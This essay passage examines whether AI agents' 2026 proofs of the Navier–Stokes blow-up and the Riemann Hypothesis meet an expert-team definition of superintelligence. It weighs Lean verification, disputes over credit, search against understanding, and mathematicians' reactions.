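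The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could exchange messages only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove statements A and B, and others tried to prove C and D.

The first success was on one of the easier problems. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the large problems. They moved agents from the other problems to it, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

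A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such ideas found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or word fragments. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, needed another 17 hours to produce and check a version of the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, put the computing cost at several million dollars. OpenAI has not published an exact figure.

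### What the Lean version guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof with no gaps or added assumptions, every step follows from the accepted axioms unless Lean itself has an error. For a proof that few people could read in a reasonable time, this is a much better guarantee than the approval of one or two referees.

As with the Erdős problems, Lean can't confirm that the formal statement matches the original one. Suppose the statement in Lean required the force to be smooth only before the blow-up, not at the blow-up itself. The easy trick with the infinite force would then prove it, and Lean would accept the proof without a warning. Somebody who knows the official problem has to compare its definitions of smoothness, force, energy and breakdown with the formal ones. This is far less work than reading the proof, but no program can be trusted to do it alone.

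A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example from school algebra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra returned a valid proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean never checked the argument they had supplied.

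Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result contains, but the corresponding Lean code needs five, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. They accept that the code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. They conclude that mathematicians should referee the paper as they would any other.

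OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The expert-team definition requires only one correct proof. But if parts of the Lean proof are new, Astra deserves some of the credit, and A is then the combination of two models rather than the unreleased one alone.

### The proof's standing in December 2026

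The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether OpenAI's solution qualifies for its prize. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's own announcement, says that the problem has "apparently been settled". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, says only that the institute is following mathematicians' growing understanding of the claims, and defends an "unhurried" evaluation.

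Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) explains that the Clay Institute can consider a solution for the prize only after it has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. If the institute then thinks the solution deserves detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the subject. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize, and no journal is known to have accepted its paper.

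The informal verdicts are favourable. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Anders Hansen, one of the critics of the Lean translation, also thinks the code contains a solution. Other mathematicians have started to build on the result. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) uses OpenAI's singularity to construct others near any given smooth flow. Such follow-up work is weaker evidence than a referee's report, since people can use a theorem without checking its proof.

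Two later papers describe another forced singularity. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), the fluid's top speed grows at least tenfold whenever the time left before the blow-up shrinks by a factor of 100. But *Part I* (2026) cites OpenAI's 166-page manuscript, so the two papers can't count as an independent discovery.

### How close people already were

The agents had earlier work by mathematicians to build on. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, recalls that ten years ago "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes". In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Córdoba's student Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a new way to construct singularities, which he and Córdoba then extended.

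Their method, described in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026), builds the flow in layers. It starts with a gentle flow that solves the equations under some smooth force, then adds a small correction that varies over much shorter distances. The correction has to solve the equations almost exactly by itself, so that it needs very little extra force. The gentle flow amplifies the correction until it dominates, and the correction then amplifies the next, even finer one in the same way. The speeds grow without limit as the layers accumulate, while the extra forces become small enough that their sum may stay smooth.

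By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used layers to make the Euler equations blow up, but their total force was not smooth. According to *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), it could be differentiated only about one and a half times, in the sense of fractional derivatives. They and Fan Zheng later obtained a blow-up for a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction, again with a force that was not smooth. They did all this without AI, but had yet to obtain a blow-up with a smooth force and full-strength friction.

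Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but did this in his spare time, closed the first gap for the Euler equations. They had a Lean-verified proof by August 22, and on September 7, the night before OpenAI's announcement, they released drafts covering three sets of fluid equations. They used Claude and Codex heavily. Buckmaster said that progress had been slow for most of the year before the work succeeded.

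Tao wrote about these drafts before OpenAI announced anything. He reported that experts now widely expected a singularity in Navier–Stokes with a smooth force, and probably even without a force. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not reached this goal, but their progress made it look "very feasible to complete these goals in the near future". Tao's assessment is the best evidence about what experts could have done, because he didn't yet know that a machine had done it. The 90-year history is misleading because people had spent only about five years trying the method that worked, and by Buckmaster's account "almost nobody" was using it.

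On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. If it is correct, it also settles statement C, since a force of zero is smooth. They again relied heavily on AI. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they took a different route, finding an approximate solution numerically and then proving that an exact one lies close to it. The paper comes with a Lean proof. But it depends on a numerical certificate that had not appeared by late November, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, and nobody outside the team had reported checking that the formal statement matched the problem.

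### Whether the machine worked independently

Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept drafts of their work in sessions with Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had had access to these sessions. By his account, the company told him the model had not looked up user data. When he asked again about training, he said, he "did not get an answer". He said he was not making an accusation.

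OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thinks it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It adds that the proofs differ considerably and that, for the Euler equations, the pair used a force and OpenAI's agents did not. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for the Euler result with a force. Buckmaster also complained about how OpenAI had negotiated over publication and authorship, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

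Outsiders can't settle the question about training without seeing the data. But even if the model learned nothing from the sessions, the agents had other human help. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone but says that it "does not come out of a vacuum", because the proof's strategy is closely related to that of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. OpenAI's paper cites their work.

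The rumour may have helped more than it seems, because OpenAI's staff believed that someone had solved two of the problems and so had a good reason not to give up. The staff also chose which problem to focus on and moved ideas between groups. As far as anyone has shown, they did not supply the proof, so it is fair to say that A solved P. But this A includes several people at OpenAI as well as its agents, and nobody knows how the agents would have done on their own with six problems.

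### Scoring the time

The agents were far faster than people. Bubeck's group used them to solve the problem in 88 hours, which is a little over two working weeks for a mathematician who works 40 hours a week.

This speed does not count under the expert-team definition. It would count under a definition with a time limit, but the result would depend on when people are said to have started. They had 92 years if they started with Leray in 1934, but only five if they started with Martínez-Zoroa's dissertation. Under the definition by Genewein and colleagues, the experts would have ten years but only the knowledge of 2010, so they would not have the method of layers that the agents could read about.

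### Scoring the team

Converting the run into human labour is one way to decide how large a team would be a fair match for 10,000 agents, but three conversions give very different answers.

| What is converted | Size of the run | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 880,000 agent-hours | 440 working years of 2,000 hours |
| Text | 130 billion tokens, or about 100 billion words | 50,000 working years, at 1,000 words an hour |
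| Money | perhaps $5 million | 50 working years, at $100,000 a year |

The first figure is 10,000 agents multiplied by 88 hours. It is probably an upper bound, because OpenAI moved many of the agents to the problem partway through. The second is even less reliable as a measure of thought, since mathematicians do much of their thinking without writing it down, while a language model has to write out most of its reasoning. The third is based on an assumed cost that fits Bubeck's "several million". Its advantage is that it describes a real choice, because anyone with that money could have hired ten specialists for five years.

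A single mathematician is too weak a comparison on any of these measures. Even the 50 years in the last row are longer than a 40-year career, and the 440 years in the first row equal eleven careers. Beating one person would mainly show that OpenAI had more labour.

The whole field's labour is closer in size to the agents'. Just five people working on the problem full-time since 1934 would have put in 460 years, slightly more than the agents did. The field's real total may be much higher, but nobody has counted it. However, the field never worked as one team. Its members taught, pursued other problems and mostly tried methods that failed, and each generation had to learn the subject again. The agents could also read the field's results, so they drew on its labour as well as their own.

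The fairest comparison for this swarm would be a team of perhaps 50 specialists who knew the method of layers, had several years of funding and could share every partial result, but no such team existed. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports a similar shortage in another Millennium problem. Edward Witten, who helped to write that problem's official description, believes that people could have finished part of it by the 1990s if there had been "ten Balabans". The mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed the main techniques for it in the 1980s. The same may be true of Martínez-Zoroa and Navier–Stokes, in which case the machine beat a field with too few people working on the right idea.

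The result also depends on which tools the team may use. If it may use any tool that existed before machine A, that includes the versions of Claude and Codex that Buckmaster and Alpöge used for their August proof, since OpenAI started to train its model six days later. Buckmaster and Alpöge would then count as a two-person human team that had already solved a closely related problem. The best team on record without AI is Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, who were further from solving the Navier–Stokes problem.

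### Scoring the reach

The machine almost certainly fails the fourth condition, that no team could ever have solved the problem. Tao judged that people using AI tools were likely to solve it soon. It is harder to say when people without such tools would have solved it, but Martínez-Zoroa, who was still improving the method, said that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves", which suggests he didn't think the problem was beyond him.

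Because the definition gives experts unlimited time, the proof fails to meet it even on a pessimistic estimate of their chances. Suppose that experts without AI had only a 2% chance of finding the proof in any given year. They would then have an 87% chance of finding it within a century and a 98% chance within two. The proof would meet the definition only if their yearly chance were zero or fell towards zero so fast that they might never succeed. The field showed no sign of that, having moved from disbelief to near-certainty in ten years.

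The November proof can't confirm this directly, because it came ten weeks after OpenAI published its own. Its authors already knew that a forced fluid could blow up, may have learned from the agents' method, and had newer AI tools. It is too late to withhold OpenAI's proof and see what specialists would find without it.

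## Search and understanding

Under the expert-team definition, how a machine solves a problem doesn't matter, so the Navier–Stokes proof would count just as much if OpenAI's agents had found it by trying every possible proof in turn. Computers had settled several famous problems largely by search long before 2026, and hardly anyone called those computers smart.

### Three results that rest on search

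In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough for any map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake in it eleven years later. Appel and Haken's computer proof of 1976 still uses Kempe's main idea. If some maps need five colours, the smallest of them can't contain a country with only three neighbours. Otherwise one could shrink that country to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours, then put the country back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has.

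Appel and Haken drew up a list of more than 1,800 arrangements of countries. They showed, mostly by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that the map couldn't contain any of them, so no such map exists. No person would have had the patience for the computer's part, but Appel and Haken devised the strategy, so it is hard to say that the machine solved the problem.

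Deep Blue did more by itself in 1997. It examined about 200 million chess positions a second and scored them using some 8,000 features that its developers had built in. Nate Silver recounts in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Deep Blue made a pointless rook move near the end of the first game, and that Kasparov took it as a sign of very deep calculation. According to Murray Campbell, one of the developers, a bug had made the program pick a move at random.

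The third program worked on Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The problem is called "Boolean" because each number has two possible values. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

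There are 2^7825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825, a figure with 2,356 digits, so no computer could try them all. Instead, the program used each choice of colour to force others. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 has to be blue. If 12 is blue as well, 13 has to be red, because 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple. When such a chain ended in a contradiction, the program had ruled out every colouring that started with those choices. It also recorded the reason so that it wouldn't run into the same contradiction again.

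Heule and colleagues split the work into about a million cases. Their program picked a number whose colour would force the colours of many others, made it red in one case and blue in the other, and then split both cases again the same way. It split more finely where the remaining problem looked hard. A cluster of 800 processors finished all the cases in about two days, while a single processor would have needed more than four years. A separate program checked the full proof, which takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 1,000 characters a minute without stopping would need about 380,000 years to read it.

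This result comes closest of the three to meeting the expert-team definition, if the human team is barred from using computers or exhaustive search. When the program finished, nobody knew of an argument that a person could follow, though one may exist. The 200 terabytes contain no explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825 and not at 9,000.

### Moving the bar

Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked about such changes of mind, saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

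Hofstadter's change of mind is defensible. Chess mattered to him mainly as an indicator of other abilities. People who play it very well can usually do other difficult things, so it was reasonable to expect the same of a machine, but Deep Blue proved this expectation wrong. People applied a similar standard to each other long before computers. Zacharias Dase, a German born in 1824, could multiply two 100-digit numbers in his head in under nine hours. Mathematicians who knew him admired this but reported that they couldn't teach him elementary mathematics, and they didn't consider him a great mind.

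But if someone drops every indicator as soon as a machine meets it, no machine could ever prove them wrong. Naming the indicator beforehand helps, and some people had named a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Yudkowsky's view that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. The article also mentions the opposite possibility, that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

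Most definitions of superintelligence require breadth, so doubts about a machine's breadth are not new. But anyone who in 2025 accepted solving the Riemann Hypothesis as a sufficient sign of superintelligence, and now also requires the machine to plan a wedding, has raised the standard.

### Block's table and Searle's room

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic argument for judging a machine by its method. In a 1981 paper, he imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. Their machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with what the judge has typed so far, and types the next line. It would pass any hour-long conversation test, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, two machines can behave identically even though only one is intelligent.

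A real machine of this kind plays chess endings. In 2012 programmers in Moscow completed tables that give the outcome of every position with up to seven pieces. A program with these tables plays such endings perfectly, far better than any person, just by looking up the position after each possible move. In one of these positions, the winning side needs 549 moves against the best defence, which no grandmaster could hope to find unaided.

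The usual reply to Block is that his full table could not physically exist. Aaronson's similar table of conversations would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Even if every atom could store one entry, the table would cover only conversations of up to 54 characters, less than a line of print. Block could answer that he was making a point about the concept of intelligence, for which an imaginary machine is enough. But the reply is a good one for judging real machines, because a machine of ordinary size that gets through a long and varied conversation must be working out its answers somehow.

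This reply helps the expert-team definition much less, because the machine has to solve only one problem. A table with one entry is easy to build if somebody has the answer. A tester could rule out such a table by changing the problem slightly and asking again, but the definition doesn't require this.

Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can never be enough for understanding, because the man in his Chinese room does everything a computer does when it runs a program by following the rules, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

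Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics don't accept this either, because the process the man carries out may understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understands the language though no single nerve cell does. The thought experiment also depends on imagining a man who answers at a normal pace, and it's hard to have reliable intuitions about one who needs thousands of years for each fragment of a word.

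If Searle is right, no computer understands anything merely by running a program, so his argument doesn't distinguish Deep Blue from a machine that explains its proofs well. He could also accept that such a machine solves problems no human team can, in which case it would meet the expert-team definition without understanding anything.

### Chollet's measure of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to judging intelligence by skill alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a system almost any amount of skill at a particular task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He therefore wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula is

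**intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × D ÷ (P + E) ]**

Here w is the value the tester places on the task, and D is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. P is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and E is the information it gained from experience. If two systems reach the same skill at the same task, but one needed ten times as much prior knowledge and experience, that one scores a tenth as much.

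Deep Blue does very badly on this measure, since nearly all its skill came from its developers. AlphaZero, a later Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, is harder to judge. It played about 44 million games against itself, about 600 times as many as the 73,000 a grandmaster would play at ten a day for 20 years. But AlphaZero started with only the rules, while the grandmaster had coaches, books that record centuries of other people's games, and a brain that evolved to handle objects in space. To compare the two, one would have to decide how much those advantages count. Chollet defines these quantities in terms of the shortest possible programs, which, as with Legg and Hutter's formula, no computer can find in general.

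His measure is probably a better guide than the expert-team definition to how a system will handle an unfamiliar task, but it is a worse guide to what the system can do today. For example, a hospital that wants a diagnosis has little reason to care how many scans the program learned from.

### What experts do

Search may seem less mechanical when compared with how human experts work. In a 2017 paper on how quickly superintelligence might arrive, Kaj Sotala argued that expertise consists largely of recognising patterns and running mental simulations, both of which machines can do.

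There is good evidence for the first part. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master put about 16 pieces in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Evidently he had learned to recognise the groups of pieces that occur in real games, rather than having a better memory in general. The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar when he interviewed fire commanders, who rarely compared several plans. They recognised the kind of fire, imagined carrying out the first plan that occurred to them, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem.

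AlphaZero works in a loosely similar way. Its neural network suggests promising moves and judges positions, and a search plays out the consequences. In 2018 its developers reported that it examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, then a more conventional program, examined 60 million. Yet in a match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. Deep Blue examined more than 3,000 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero but was a much weaker player.

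Solving a hard problem by search therefore depends heavily on how the search is guided. Levin's search, guided only by a preference for short programs, is too slow to be practical. Even the triples program depended on a good rule for choosing which number to split on. People wrote that rule, whereas AlphaZero learned its judgement from its own games, which seems a better reason to give it some credit than the amount of searching it did.

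A machine may also solve problems without following human methods. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes his research group in Cambridge, which has tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by first working out how people do it. He now accepts that language models can prove such theorems without the group's insights. He still thinks human methods are worth understanding, but the group has lost one of its main reasons for studying them.

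### Testing for understanding

People can't see understanding directly, so they have to test for it, as teachers do with students. *AI aces math. Can Korea's classrooms catch up?* (Kwon, 2026), a column by a professor of mathematics education in Seoul, proposes asking students to explain why they chose a particular route to the answer, solve a problem in two ways and say which is better, and find the flaw in a proof that looks sound. The same tests could be given to a machine.

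Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, distinguishes a proof from a "motivated explanation", which makes clear how somebody could have thought of each idea. A proof may start with a definition without saying why it is needed, whereas a motivated explanation introduces the definition only after the reader has seen the problem it is meant to solve. It may also help to begin with a simple idea that turns out to be wrong. Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, admits that he is biased towards explanation. He also accepts that no program like Lean will ever check whether an explanation is motivated. A language model may therefore give a fluent account that has little to do with how it found the proof, and a person has to ask follow-up questions to find out.

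Shortening a proof is easier to measure. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a new proof of the four-colour theorem that needed only 633 arrangements. They still used a computer, but their version was much easier to check. But a smaller file doesn't always reflect better understanding. Heule and colleagues compressed their 200-terabyte proof to 68 gigabytes, from which a computer can reconstruct the whole proof, and the smaller version explains no more than the larger one.

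A solver that understands a solution should also be able to apply it to related problems. The triples program does poorly on this test. In 2016 nobody knew what happens with three colours, and the two-colour proof didn't help them find out. Someone who knew why two colours fail would at least have had somewhere to start. Kempe's argument about countries does much better, because people were still building on it almost a century later, even though his proof was wrong.

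### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Teaching is perhaps the hardest of these tests, because another mind has to acquire the ability. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero had chess ideas that the best players lacked, and whether those players could learn them.

The researchers first searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished its preferred line of play from inferior ones, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the weaker network then chose better moves in other positions of the same type. They also discarded concepts that already seemed to be present in the games of strong human players.

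Four leading grandmasters then each worked through 36 to 48 positions in three stages. They first chose moves without help. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, with the lines it had calculated but no explanation in words. Finally they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four players found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first. The largest gain was from 0% to 42%, and the smallest was from 38% to 44%.

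These results are encouraging but weak. Each stage had 12 to 16 positions, so the smallest gain amounts to a single move. There was no control group of grandmasters who practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The players may also have learned what sort of move AlphaZero tends to choose without learning why it is good, since the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The researchers, not AlphaZero, found the concepts, selected the examples and arranged the lessons, so the study is better evidence that people can learn from a machine than that the machine can teach.

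### Proofs that nobody can read

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes paper without much help of this kind. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several mathematicians accept that the proof is correct but call its 166 pages nearly unreadable. James Maynard said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the paper doesn't distinguish important parts from routine ones or show how each idea feeds into the rest. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster called the paper terribly written. He was also unhappy with his own rushed drafts, but said that at least their introduction had all the key ideas.

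They were speaking about two weeks after the paper appeared, and specialists can take much longer than that to absorb a difficult proof written by a person. OpenAI was also in a hurry. A badly written paper is therefore fairly weak evidence about what the agents understood, as it would be for a human author. It is much better evidence that OpenAI had not made explanation a priority.

The company's October release of several hundred papers had the same fault on a larger scale. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, finds "tremendous ideas" in them but calls the papers atrociously written and says some are wrong. A number theorist like Calegari would probably not have found ideas to admire if the machines had only searched blindly.

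Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is an even more extreme case, because he published no readable version. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes the release as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that look after Lean and its library certified that the code contains a correct statement of the hypothesis and a proof of it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's checker in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in the others. Alpöge initially said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later said this was a joke. Landymore's (2026) *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* puts the length at 60,000 pages.

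Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times, he said that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his summary of them might make no sense. He also expects most of the code to turn out to be unnecessary. He had therefore not yet passed the tests of explaining and shortening.

Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so many mathematicians cared more about why it was true. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized such problems because a solution would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof may well contain one or the other, but nobody could identify it in the first days after the announcement. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Calegari defended Alpöge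 using the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In that comparison, Alpöge had found the right book but didn't claim to have written it in the usual sense.

This defence is odd for anyone who thinks the proof shows intelligence. Nearly all the books in a library of every possible book are nonsense, so finding the right one would be hopeless without a very good sense of where to look.

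### The medallists' statement and its critics

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao published a statement by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. More than 7,200 people had signed the statement by September 16.

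The signatories argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem almost always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. If companies produce solutions much faster than mathematicians can do this, the solutions may pile up without the understanding. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25, compared it to dropping someone on the summit of Everest from the air, which is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*).

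Their argument is mainly about what mathematics is for, but it applies to the expert-team definition because that definition also counts solved problems. If solving a problem was good evidence of insight only because people couldn't solve it without insight, it may be much weaker evidence when a machine solves it.

Gowers agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign the statement, mainly because mathematicians don't all share the priority it assigns them. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while for others solving problems is a means to understanding. Many, including Gowers by his own account, fall elsewhere on this spectrum than the statement implies they should, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

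He does agree that people learn from working on a problem, even when they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by looking at the gaps between them. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found that something similar happens with every power. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand the subject much better when a teacher covered it years later. If a machine had simply given him a proof, he would not have made this discovery.

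In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that people keep changing their minds about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. Geometers once relied on constructions, later mathematicians accepted long symbolic calculations, and some now accept proofs that no individual can fully grasp. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they have never fully understood. If a machine solves a celebrated problem, people may discover that the problem never required exceptional human ingenuity.

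Nguyen works for a company that competes in this field, but recent history supports part of what he says. In 2022 two mathematicians published a computer-assisted proof that a version of the Euler equations can break down, and Quanta Magazine's *Computer Proof ‘Blows Up’ Centuries-Old Fluid Equations* (2022) reported that it made people ask what a proof is. Four years later, most experts accepted OpenAI's far less readable proof within weeks because Lean had checked it. Their standards for accepting a proof had changed a good deal, but apparently not their standards for understanding one, since the same people complained that they had learned nothing from it.

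Nguyen's last point also comes close to changing the standard after a machine has met it. If every problem a machine solves turns out not to have needed ingenuity, then no machine can ever show ingenuity by solving problems. He presents this as good news, but a sceptic about machine intelligence could make the same point.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich who wrote the second response, blames mathematicians too. He argues that universities have judged people by their publications for decades, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing what universities reward. He also questions the assumption that AI will become excellent at proving theorems but not at the rest of mathematics.

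Both sides can find support in the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Nguyen cites it as a human proof, thousands of pages long, that no single person can fully absorb. Calegari recalls that its completion was announced in 1983, about 20 years too early. Many mathematicians then lost interest in the field because its famous problem seemed solved, although deep questions remained. Calegari compares OpenAI's October papers to a smudged copy of the classification scattered over a group theorist's floor. He wants mathematicians to do the slow work of sorting the papers out, and universities to hire people who do.

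### Whether the machine understands and whether people learn

Much of this debate confuses whether a machine understands its solution with whether people learn anything from it, though the two questions can have different answers.

People can learn from a machine that understands nothing. Chess books had taught since the nineteenth century that a knight could hold out against two bishops if the defender reached a certain set-up. In 1983 Ken Thompson computed a table of every position with two bishops against a knight and found that the bishops win even against that set-up. Although nobody thinks the table understood chess, players studied it and changed the books.

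Readers' difficulty with a result also doesn't show that whoever found it lacked understanding. Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, filled notebooks with formulas but hardly any proofs, and other mathematicians spent decades working out why the formulas were true. Likewise, Maynard's difficulty with the Navier–Stokes paper doesn't show that OpenAI's agents understood nothing.

To test whether a solver understands its solution, an examiner could change the problem and question the solver about the new version. For example, mathematicians proved decades ago that a smooth flow stays smooth in two dimensions. A solver that understands its three-dimensional blow-up should be able to point to the step that fails in two dimensions. That step should involve vortex stretching, which can't happen in a flat fluid. Textbooks explain this, so a language model might only be repeating them. A careful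 examiner would therefore change the equations in a way that has no published answer.

To test whether people learn from the proof, one could copy the grandmaster study and give specialists a set of related open problems before they read OpenAI's paper and another set afterwards. A comparison group would spend the same months on the older work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If the first group improved no more than the second, the proof would have settled the problem without improving specialists' ability to solve related ones.
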